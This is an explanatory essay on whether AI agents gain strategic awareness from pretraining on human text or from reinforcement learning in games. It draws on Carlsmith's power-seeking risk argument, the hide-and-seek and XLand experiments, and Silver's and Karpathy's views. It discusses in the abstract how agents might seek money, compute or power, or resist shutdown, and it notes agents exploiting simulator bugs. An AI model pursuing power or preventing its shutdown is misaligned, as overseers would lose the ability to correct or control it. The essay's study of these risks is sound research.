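# Where AI agents get their strategic awareness: pretraining on human text or training in games

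## What strategic awareness is, and two ways to train an agent

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has strategic awareness if the models of the world it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. The term comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, where researchers use it in an argument about loss of control. An AI agent, a system that acts in pursuit of an objective, may have reason to acquire money or computing power, or to prevent its own shutdown, but it can act on that reason only if its models reflect that these things would help it achieve its objective.

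In the late 2010s, developers trained some of the best-known agents by trial and error in games, and it was plausible that richer game worlds would eventually produce agents with a broad picture of how the world works. Developers of the leading agents of 2026 instead first train a language model to predict human text, which describes people, companies, governments and computers, and then train that model to act. This may also change where strategic awareness comes from, depending on what the term covers and what each method trains a system to represent.

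### The definition and its two conditions

The definition comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report examines a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. The first premise describes systems that plan, are strategically aware, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy.

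In Carlsmith's sense, a system plans if it uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes in order to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. A planner is strategically aware if its models are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough to represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of getting and keeping various kinds of power over people and their surroundings. Power here roughly means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives.

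This requires the system to have models that are broad and accurate enough, and to use those models when it makes plans. A system that meets only the first condition has strategic knowledge without strategic awareness.

Carlsmith illustrates the standard by asking what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer these questions about as well as people can. He treats the property as a matter of degree and does not require any particular algorithm. It is enough that an observer who assumed such planning would predict the system's behaviour correctly.

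Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, as a genuine planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. He says that even if a system like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had sophisticated enough models, it would qualify only if it used them to generate plans.

Both questions concern the system itself, which makes them harder than they look. A system could know a lot about what happens when AIs in general resist shutdown and still fail to apply any of it to its own case. Carlsmith points to a closely related concept, which he credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, lists what such an agent would have to understand: that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals of their own,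 and that the wider world is relevant to its goals. Part of this is now called situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition in its restatement of Carlsmith's argument.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written $\pi_\theta$, gives the probability of each possible action, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the neural network that computes those probabilities. Training alters the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,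 define the quantity to maximise as the expected sum of discounted rewards. Written out term by term, it is

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on up to the last step, $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive late. The usual reason for discounting, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives, is that a longer delay brings more uncertainty about the outcome.

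The discount matters especially for power, because gaining power tends to mean giving up some reward now for more later. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A resource that yields one extra unit of reward at every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second. An agent that discounts heavily therefore has little incentive to secure such a resource, however useful it would be in the long run.

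The formula has no term for knowledge. Training strengthens a representation only if it changes the agent's actions in a way that raises reward in the training environment. If control of a ramp decides who wins, training favours a network that keeps track of the ramp and of what happens to whoever holds it. An environment without people, prices or an electricity supply offers no reward for representing them. The objective does favour sensitivity to consequences, because the agent's actions help determine what it encounters next. This sensitivity need not involve an explicit model that the agent consults, since *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats an internal world model as an optional component of an agent.

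### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The data are human texts, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After "The quick brown fox", to use the example in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it should give a high probability to "jumps". Wang and colleagues write the objective as an average log-probability to maximise. With the sign reversed, it becomes a loss to minimise:

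$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(x^{t}\mid x^{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $|x|$ is its length in tokens, $x^t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x^{<t}$ is everything before it. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens gives "jumps" a probability of 1/32,000 and has a loss of about 10.37 on that token. If the probability rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69, and if it rises to 1, the loss falls to zero.

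Anything that makes the next token easier to predict lowers this loss. The model can complete the sentence about the fox by memorising it. A newspaper report on a hostile takeover is easier to predict if the model represents who owns the shares, what the directors can do to block a sale, and what usually happens to the directors afterwards. A discussion among engineers about a failed data centre is easier to predict if the model represents what servers do without power. Wang and colleagues note that the objective gives every token equal weight, whatever its quality or later usefulness, and they describe the outcome of training on trillions of tokens as broad world knowledge. The model learns about subjects such as shutdown and corporate control to the extent that people write about them, without anyone having to select those subjects in advance.

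The two objectives are more similar than they look from their formulas. Wang and colleagues derive both training rules from a single expression, in which each update raises the log-probability of some token in proportion to a coefficient. In pretraining, the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from human text. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on reward and the tokens or actions come from the model's own attempts. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) even treats next-token prediction as a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards only the token the text actually contains. Seen this way, the main difference is that a pretraining text is fixed, so a wrong guess about the third word does not change the fourth, whereas a bad move in a game changes the rest of the game.

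### The two questions put to four systems

Carlsmith's test separates four kinds of system that the word "AI" tends to lump together.

| System | Are its models broad enough? | Does it plan with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Go program | No, they cover only the board | It plans, but only over Go positions |
| Hide-and-seek agent | No, they cover at most a small simulated arena | Unclear |
| Bare text predictor | Possibly | Writing out a plan is not enough to show it |
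| Agent built on that predictor | Possibly, through pretraining | Possibly, and perhaps only on some tasks |

More computing power would help a Go program like AlphaGo, because it could examine more continuations before each move. But the program cannot represent this fact. Its model relates moves to later board positions, and no move can get it a faster processor or prevent someone from switching it off.

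The hide-and-seek agents are a more interesting failure. OpenAI trained two teams in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was directly rewarded for touching objects. As Carlsmith recounts, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away beforehand. Researchers call such an escalating series of challenges an autocurriculum. Extra resources therefore have something like a value in this world, since whoever controls the ramp tends to win. But the resources are only blocks and ramps, and the arena has no humans and no off switch. Carlsmith also leaves open how much planning to ascribe to the agents, since learned habits could produce the same manoeuvres.

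A bare text predictor has the opposite profile. People have written about both test questions for decades, and a good predictor may well continue either with a sensible answer. Carlsmith's example is a prompt that announces an excellent business plan. The model may supply one, but producing the text of a plan differs from choosing an output for the effects it will have. He repeats the point in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), where he distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning. But he allows in his 2021 report that training a sufficiently sophisticated system to predict text could produce internal planning that its designers neither intended nor noticed, and a sample of its output would not settle whether this had happened.

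The fourth system starts from the predictor and adds further training. Developers typically train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or on a check such as whether a program passes its tests. A single procedure can combine the two objectives. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes one in which the model generates several answers, a filter discards those that earned no reward, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Developers also connect the model to tools, so that its output can run code or send a message.

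Such an agent can get its answers to both questions from pretraining and can also pursue an objective over many steps, so it is the only one of the four that could plausibly meet both conditions. Carlsmith judged in the 2025 essay that existing agents already made plans and acted on them, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to tell whether the plans they considered included illicit ways of gaining power. The second condition requires an agent to use its knowledge when it plans, and an agent can have the knowledge and the ability to plan without doing this. For example, an agent that repairs software might plan entirely in terms of files and error messages, without ever using what the underlying model has learned about companies or shutdown.

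### Two routes, and three meanings of "source"

Section 3.2 of Carlsmith's 2021 report, on available techniques, describes two kinds of training that could produce strategic awareness. In the first, developers train planners in environments with many learning agents, or through something like evolution, until the planners have a high-level picture of how the world works, and then adapt them to particular jobs. Carlsmith says developers might find this the best way to automate many tasks. The second is training on large collections of internet text, which he says seems a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

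The first remark makes a stronger claim than the second, because it describes a process that would produce planners and their world models together. The second is only about information, and leaves open whether a system that has read about power will use what it has read to plan. A footnote connects the two by suggesting that GPT-3's training and later fine-tuning may follow the same broad pattern of general learning first and specialisation later.

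So a claim about the "source" of strategic awareness can be an answer to at least three questions. One is where the knowledge comes from, such as how the system learned that computers need electricity or that a board can dismiss a chief executive. Another is where the skill in using that knowledge comes from, including noticing when it applies and carrying a plan through when circumstances change. These two questions have the same answer for an agent that learned everything in a game, because the same rewards shaped what it represents and what it does. The answers can differ for an agent built on a language model. Text may supply most of its knowledge, while its skill comes partly from written examples of people planning and partly from later practice with rewards.

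Neither of the other answers settles where an agent's goals come from. Carlsmith imagines sophisticated agents that learn to obtain bananas in a complex environment where success requires understanding humans. They might learn precisely what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever that brought bananas, but their goal would still be bananas. The reward used in training doesn't necessarily reveal the goal either. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, where a green arrow always marks the exit, may learn to look for green arrows. For pretrained systems, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, place the difficulty in fine-tuning. They ask how hard it would be to fine-tune a highly capable pretrained model to pursue goals in line with human interests.

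Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness covers both the knowledge and its use in planning, but doesn't specify the agent's goals. A researcher who says that text supplies strategic awareness may mean only the knowledge, and one who replies that prediction cannot teach a system to act may mean the skill of using it, so they could both be right.

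## The case for learning it by acting in game worlds

The main attraction of training in game worlds is that an agent that learns about rivals by losing to them already acts on what it learned. The researchers who pursued this idea in the late 2010s mostly wanted to build general intelligence, but their argument also applies to strategic awareness. If other learners compete for the same space and resources, an agent can keep earning reward only by learning what the resources are worth, what its rivals will do about them and how to keep an advantage.

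### How rivals can take the place of a designer

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with someone playing Go alone. With only black stones on the board, the best way to surround territory is to line the edge, and a learner who discovers this has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones makes this a game that has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, thought much of AI research was in the same position as the solitary player. An agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers had to keep building new environments, which takes about as much work as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem".

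Their proposed solution is the autocurriculum, in which learners set problems for one another. Suppose two agents have each settled on a strategy. When one finds a better strategy, the other gets less reward from its old one, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushes it to try something new. That in turn changes what works against it. Neither agent needs a bonus for exploring, because pursuing reward already leads it to new strategies. In self-play, where an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, its opponents also stay at about the right level of difficulty.

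The manifesto comes closest to strategic awareness in its discussion of cooperation. Each user of a shared pasture gains by taking a little more, until the pasture fails. A group can prevent this by creating an institution, such as a rule with penalties for overuse. But each member would rather leave enforcement to the others, so the group also needs a way to make people enforce the rule. Leibo and colleagues saw hints of such institutions in earlier simulations, where some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a common resource. They also cite a theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to manipulate one another to climb a dominance hierarchy. If that theory is right, social competition produces an understanding of power early on, not as a by-product of another skill.

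Leibo and colleagues are less sure that autocurricula will generate enough variety, and their answer is "Perhaps not." Competing agents can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and can forget how to beat a strategy they once defeated. Other animals also compete, but they have not built up technology as humans have. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. Much of that memory is now in writing, so an agent trained from scratch lacks what, in their account, allowed human competition to accumulate results.

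### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested the mechanism in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and for the first 40 per cent of them the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the members of each team shared a reward of +1 or −1 at every step, and if even one hider was visible, all the hiders got −1. Each side had one to three agents, and the arena held three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

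The agents went through six stages. The totals below are rough.

| Games played | Who adapts | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both teams | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Move boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
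| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Riding a box, which they call surfing, worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, and if it gripped the box beneath it, the box moved too. Surfing is good evidence that competition can produce strategies no designer planned. It also indicates that the agents were learning the physics of their simulator, including its mistakes. Some hiders learned to run out of the arena, using boxes as shields.

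The agents needed a great deal of practice. In a timed run, the standard network took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the locked-ramp stage, somewhat more than the rough total in the table. This took only 34 hours because the network was small (1.6 million weights) and many games ran in parallel. Worlds with less random variation produced fewer stages.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a curiosity reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen. This worked well when the researchers measured novelty only by the positions of the boxes. When they used a fuller description of the world, the agents moved the boxes much less, because a situation could now be new in countless uninteresting ways. Agents trained by competition didn't need the researchers to narrow the description, because an opponent's behaviour determined which objects mattered.

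The transfer results were weaker. The researchers further trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same kind of arena. Three of the tasks were locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. On these, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with a higher reward than agents trained from scratch or with curiosity. They did slightly worse than the agents trained with curiosity at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same level as agents trained from scratch but took longer.

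That last result is the most informative, because the hiders had practised building shelters most. They had learned to deny their opponents a resource, but not in a form that carried over even to a similar task with the same boxes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled with the original game and hard to reuse, and that the improvements on other tasks came from reusing what the network had learned to perceive. They also say that the arena allows a limited range of strategies, which will probably not go beyond the six stages.

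### XLand and AdA

If skills stay tied to one game, an obvious response is to train on a very large number of games. DeepMind did this with XLand, a 3D environment that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, used to generate tasks automatically. A task combined a landscape, a set of movable objects, up to three players and a goal for each player. The goals were built from simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. Each condition $\phi$ equals 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. Conditions joined by "and" make an option, options joined by "or" make a goal, and the reward for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

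$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is condition $j$ of option $i$. The minimum is 1 only if every condition in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. In hide-and-seek, each player has a single condition. The seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must not be seen. Each player knows its own goal but not the other players' goals.

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training because they are either trivial or hopeless for the agent at its current level. The system tested each task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept a task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent almost always beat the random player by some margin, and the random player did badly, which ruled out tasks that could be won by luck. As the agent improved, the tasks that passed this test became harder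 and more competitive. DeepMind trained five generations of agents this way. The best agent of each generation served as a teacher for the next generation and joined its pool of opponents.

After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent was tested on games it had never played. It earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In one test, the researchers put the target on a raised floor and provided no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving things around when nothing else works.

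They also set up a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself, but it tended to dominate much earlier, weaker versions. This looks like sensitivity to relative power, though the researchers offer the simpler explanation that cooperation only works if both players are competent enough to do their part.

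XLand also still needed a lot of work from its designers. Removing the task filter in a later generation cut performance by about 65 per cent. In early training, the agents learned nothing meaningful without the filter and a special reward for achieving a goal and then undoing it. The autocurriculum was supposed to free researchers from inventing problems by hand. They no longer wrote each task, but they still wrote the language of goals, the filter and the rules for passing skills from one generation to the next.

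DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, went further by varying the laws of the world as well as its goals. A rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The system could hide all or part of a rule, so the agent had to experiment to find out which objects combined, and a wrong combination could destroy an object it needed. There were more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent, AdA, had several attempts at each task it was given. The world was reset between attempts but AdA's memory was not, so it could use what it had learned earlier without any change to its weights.

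On 30 new tasks written by the researchers, AdA improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players did. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the similar rate of improvement is more informative than any difference in scores. AdA typically tried different combinations, found one that worked and then carried it out more efficiently. It failed a task in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arose in training. A version trained for cooperation learned to divide the work with a partner, for example by passing objects over a wall, but its partner was a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show that it would do well with a person.

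AdA is the best evidence in this line of work that an agent trained from scratch can learn within minutes how an unfamiliar world works. It is mainly evidence about skill, since what AdA learned was about coloured shapes and had to be learned again in every new task. The Adaptive Agents Team found that larger networks and larger pools of tasks both helped, though larger networks helped less when the worlds were too simple. They concluded that settings of unlimited complexity, such as those with many agents, might be especially important for further progress. The same hope appears in the 2019 manifesto, and Richard Ngo took such training seriously enough to ask, in his essay *Multi-agent safety*, how to make the resulting agents safe.

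The team hoped AdA would lead to a foundation model for reinforcement learning, an agent trained once on a huge range of tasks and then adapted to new ones. Developers did adopt general training followed by adaptation, but they mostly did the general training on text.

### From "Reward is enough" to the flat Earth

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the most general case for learning by acting in *Reward is enough*, and it did not depend on any particular game. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward for an agent acting in its environment. They argue that reward is therefore enough to produce behaviour that shows knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language and imitation, without a separate training method for each. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from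 finding them. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs a similarly wide range of abilities, including some for dealing with the family if one keeps using the kitchen. Silver and colleagues conclude that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence.

Applied to strategic awareness, the hypothesis implies that if an agent's reward depends on what people allow, fund or switch off, maximising it will require a model of people, permission, money and power supplies. That condition did not hold in XLand, where agents maximised reward for billions of steps and had no occasion to learn what a company is. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to the hypothesis more broadly, arguing that maximising reward does not explain many of the abilities on the list, including knowledge, language and social intelligence.

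Four years later, two of the four people behind the hypothesis revised the story to take account of language models. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into an era of simulation, an era of human data and an era of experience that is about to begin. They accept that training on human text produced far more general systems than training in simulations had. Their complaint is that the change sacrificed an agent's ability to discover things for itself. In the coming era, they predict, agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". Such agents would

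- learn over one long stream of experience instead of in short, separate conversations;
- act on and observe their surroundings directly, and not only through dialogue with people;
- receive rewards that come from effects in the world, such as a change in someone's health, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer;
- plan and reason about that experience in whatever form works, which may not be a human one.

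Very little of this argument requires a game. An agent can also gain the relevant kind of experience by running laboratory experiments or managing a budget, and the word "predominantly" allows for an agent that starts with human text. Sutton has separately criticised language models for imitating what people say instead of predicting what will happen, but the 2025 argument is about the limits of human data, however an agent learns from it.

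Silver illustrates those limits with a society that believes the Earth is flat. A system trained on that society's writings would believe it too, and would keep believing it unless it could test the world for itself. Pretraining rewards agreement with the text, so better prediction would only make the system express the false belief more fluently. If it could follow a ship over the horizon, or sail far enough to return to its starting point, it would see results that its model failed to predict and could then correct the model.

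This is a strong argument about knowledge that nobody has yet, but a weaker one for training in simulations. If the flat-earthers also wrote a simulator, its ships would sail on a flat sea, and an agent could run experiments there forever without finding the mistake. Go avoids this problem because the simulated game has the same rules as the real one, so whatever an agent discovers there is true. The same is true of a formal system for checking mathematical proofs. To learn about oceans, markets or governments, an agent needs contact with the real thing, or with a simulation that somebody has already checked against it.

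The shape of the Earth also isn't typical of what a strategically aware system has to know, because it doesn't depend on what people write. A board can dismiss a chief executive partly because people have written down that it can and act accordingly. A society can still be wrong about who really holds power in a company, and its texts would repeat that error, but they could hardly be wrong about most of the rules its members follow.

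### Necessary, sufficient, or the only way past human knowledge

None of the researchers discussed here makes the very strong claim that an agent could not become strategically aware without game worlds. Baker and colleagues call competition among agents "a promising path" to new skills. Leibo and colleagues say that research which only copies the abilities of individual humans is probably incomplete, which is a reason to add social interaction but not to exclude everything else. Carlsmith names training on text as another possible route. More often, people could assume that game worlds were necessary, at a time when no other method produced agents that were both capable and general.

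Silver and colleagues hypothesise that learning from reward is sufficient, though their claim is about reward in general and doesn't say how long the learning would take. Baker and colleagues think competition in open-ended physical worlds could eventually teach agents an unbounded number of skills relevant to humans. The experiments partly support these views, showing that agents can learn from scratch to use tools, divide labour, deny resources to opponents and experiment with unfamiliar rules. But the agents learned only within the worlds their designers had built, none of which contained anything like a bank or a government.

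Silver and Sutton claim that experience is the only way past human knowledge. This is compatible with text supplying nearly everything people already know. In an interview with *Wired*, reported by Folha de Pernambuco in *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source that never runs out.

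A shortcut may be enough for strategic awareness. Carlsmith's standard requires models about as accurate as people's own, and people already understand what money and computing power can do, and what happens when someone cuts the electricity, well enough to act on that knowledge. Even if Silver is right that text can never take a system beyond human knowledge, a system trained on text could still meet that standard. His argument would matter more for a system trying to find a source of power that no human had thought of.

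### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has since left DeepMind to put the idea into practice. Investors valued his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5.1 billion when it was a few months old. It had raised $1.1 billion from backers including Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*. The company plans to place agents in simulations, where they would learn by reinforcement without human data, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned without human games. Silver calls the intended result a superlearner. If it works, he says, the achievement will be comparable to Darwin's, because it will provide a law that explains all intelligence as Darwin's explained all life. He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers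 the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

Most of what the company has made public since then concerns its computing power and staff. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to provide computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it hired six senior people and gave them the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, has the same name as one of the XLand researchers. Folha de Pernambuco describes the company as working in secrecy. The investment shows that people with money and experience take the approach seriously, but neither the funding nor the hiring is evidence about what an agent would learn in the company's simulations.

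The contents of those simulations matter a lot for strategic awareness. Silver told *Wired* that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics by itself. An agent can discover physical laws in a world without people if the simulated physics is right, but it can't discover forms of government without a society to govern. Ineffable's designers could build a simulated society with laws and markets, but then human knowledge would enter through the design of the world instead of through text. Or they could leave the agents to develop institutions among themselves, as Leibo and colleagues imagined. Those agents might understand power in their own society very well, but they would still have to learn how it works in ours.

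## The case that human text already supplies it

The view that human text is the main source of strategic awareness is based on the fact that people have already written a great deal about how power works in their own society. An agent that starts from those writings doesn't need a simulation to rediscover it. Supporters argue that a model cannot predict very well what people with plans, rivals and superiors write unless it represents them. They also argue that an agent with such representations needs far less trial and error to learn to act.

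### Why prediction rewards a model of people

Suppose a company's finance director sends this memo to the head of a robotics project, and the memo later becomes training data:

> The executive committee voted on Monday to close your project on 30 June. In March you asked for three more months, and we agreed because you expected a customer by May. No customer has signed. If you want to appeal, write to the

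The next word is "board". Grammar narrows it to a noun or noun phrase, but many nouns would fit. A model that has learned only grammar might spread its probability evenly over 50 nouns, for a loss of 3.91. A model that represents a chain of command, in which an appeal goes to a body above the one that made the decision, might give "board" a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69.

Later lines depend on what each person wants and on what happened before. The project head wants to keep her team together, so her reply may offer to continue on half the budget. The finance director wants to stop spending, so he will probably ask for a list of contracts to cancel. He is less likely to agree to a second extension because the first produced no customer. If a trainee had sent the same memo, the next message might well be a correction from someone senior. A predictor that ignores authority, motives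 and history will repeatedly get such lines wrong in memos, novels, court records and news reports.

The gain on any one text is small. In a 300-token memo, predicting "board" better lowers the average loss by about 0.01, and most of the other tokens depend on spelling, grammar and stock phrases. But the same relations recur in a huge number of texts with different names, dates and companies, so a general representation of them improves prediction on all these texts, which memorising one memo would not do.

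This means that training rewards a model of people, but it doesn't prove that the network has learned one. A network could also predict "board" because the word often follows "appeal" in business writing, and its loss would fall just as much. As evidence that language models go further, Ngo and colleagues cite Andreas (2022), which indicates that the models represent the goals and predictions of human writers and use them to imitate those writers. We would need to measure how much the models know about institutions.

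The memo is about a robotics project, but people write in much the same way about closing a data centre or withdrawing software. These texts describe who can order a shutdown, who can delay it and what usually happens to those who try.

### Universe, and why web agents came too early

XLand had no companies or governments, but OpenAI had earlier tried reinforcement learning on a world full of human institutions. Its announcement *Universe* (2016) described a platform on which an agent could use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release had a thousand environments, including Flash games, *Grand Theft Auto V* and browser tasks such as replying to a simulated email. Developers usually started each agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI hoped that a wide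 range of tasks would instead give agents reusable world knowledge. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2016) took the effort behind the launch as a sign that the new battleground in AI was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

The early agents did well at fast games. After an hour of training, one scored +17 at a sped-up version of Pong, while humans scored −11, on a scale from −21 to 21. Some of the browser tasks were hard to explore by trial and error, but OpenAI could solve them by training an agent to copy recorded human demonstrations. The survey *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) notes that agents in World of Bits, the related platform for web tasks, completed some of the tasks but scored low compared with human users.

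Andrej Karpathy worked on these browser tasks at OpenAI and discussed the period in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls the years of reinforcement learning on games a misstep, and says OpenAI made it too. He says he was always suspicious of games as a route to general intelligence. He wanted something that could do knowledge work in the actual digital world, as an accountant does, and he didn't see how games would lead to that.

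Universe did include web pages, but Karpathy says it failed because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward on web tasks. Without rewards it has nothing to learn from, however much computing power it uses. The agent lacked the representations that a network acquires in pretraining. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy thinks they "have to get the language model first".

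So putting people and institutions into an environment isn't enough to give an agent strategic awareness. An agent that never gets far enough to earn a reward can click on a bank's website for years without learning what a bank is. But Karpathy is judging with hindsight, and computing power and network design also improved between the two periods. Without controlled comparisons, his account can't show how much of the difference comes from text.

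Karpathy also calls pretraining "crappy evolution", because it gives a network the kind of head start that evolution gives a newborn zebra, which can run within minutes. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network both picks up facts and develops circuits for general skills, such as learning a new pattern from examples in its prompt. He suspects that models rely too much on remembered facts, and he would like to remove some of that knowledge and keep the general skills, which he calls the cognitive core.

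So Karpathy agrees that pretraining must come first, but he doesn't think stored knowledge is the most valuable thing it provides. A cognitive core might have to look up who controls a company's budget before it could plan around that person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the idea will fail because knowledge is integral to thinking. He says an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would effectively be rather dumb. If he is right, developers can't easily remove the strategic knowledge that text provides while keeping the general skills.

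### How prior knowledge shortens the search

A simplified example shows how badly random search does on long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent can choose among 100 actions at each step, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{10}=10^{-20}$$

Now suppose the agent has a prior, meaning expectations it had before it tried the task, and the prior narrows each step to three equally likely actions, one of them correct. The probability becomes

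$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{59{,}049}\approx 1.7\times 10^{-5}$$

At a million attempts per second, the random agent would take about three million years on average to first succeed, while the agent with the prior would take less than a tenth of a second.

The example assumes that a single mistake ruins the attempt, that reward comes only at the end, and that the agent doesn't change its behaviour before its first success. It also assumes that the prior never excludes the correct action. If the prior excludes it at even one step, the agent will never succeed unless it sometimes ignores the prior. The last row below is for an agent that picks from all 100 actions a tenth of the time.

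| What the agent starts with | Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Three options per step, always including the correct one | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | 59,049 |
| The same, but the correct action is missing at one step | 0 | Never succeeds |
| The same gap, with a tenth of choices made at random from all 100 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | About 50 million |

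A prior with a gap can be worse than no prior, but a little random exploration makes it useful again.

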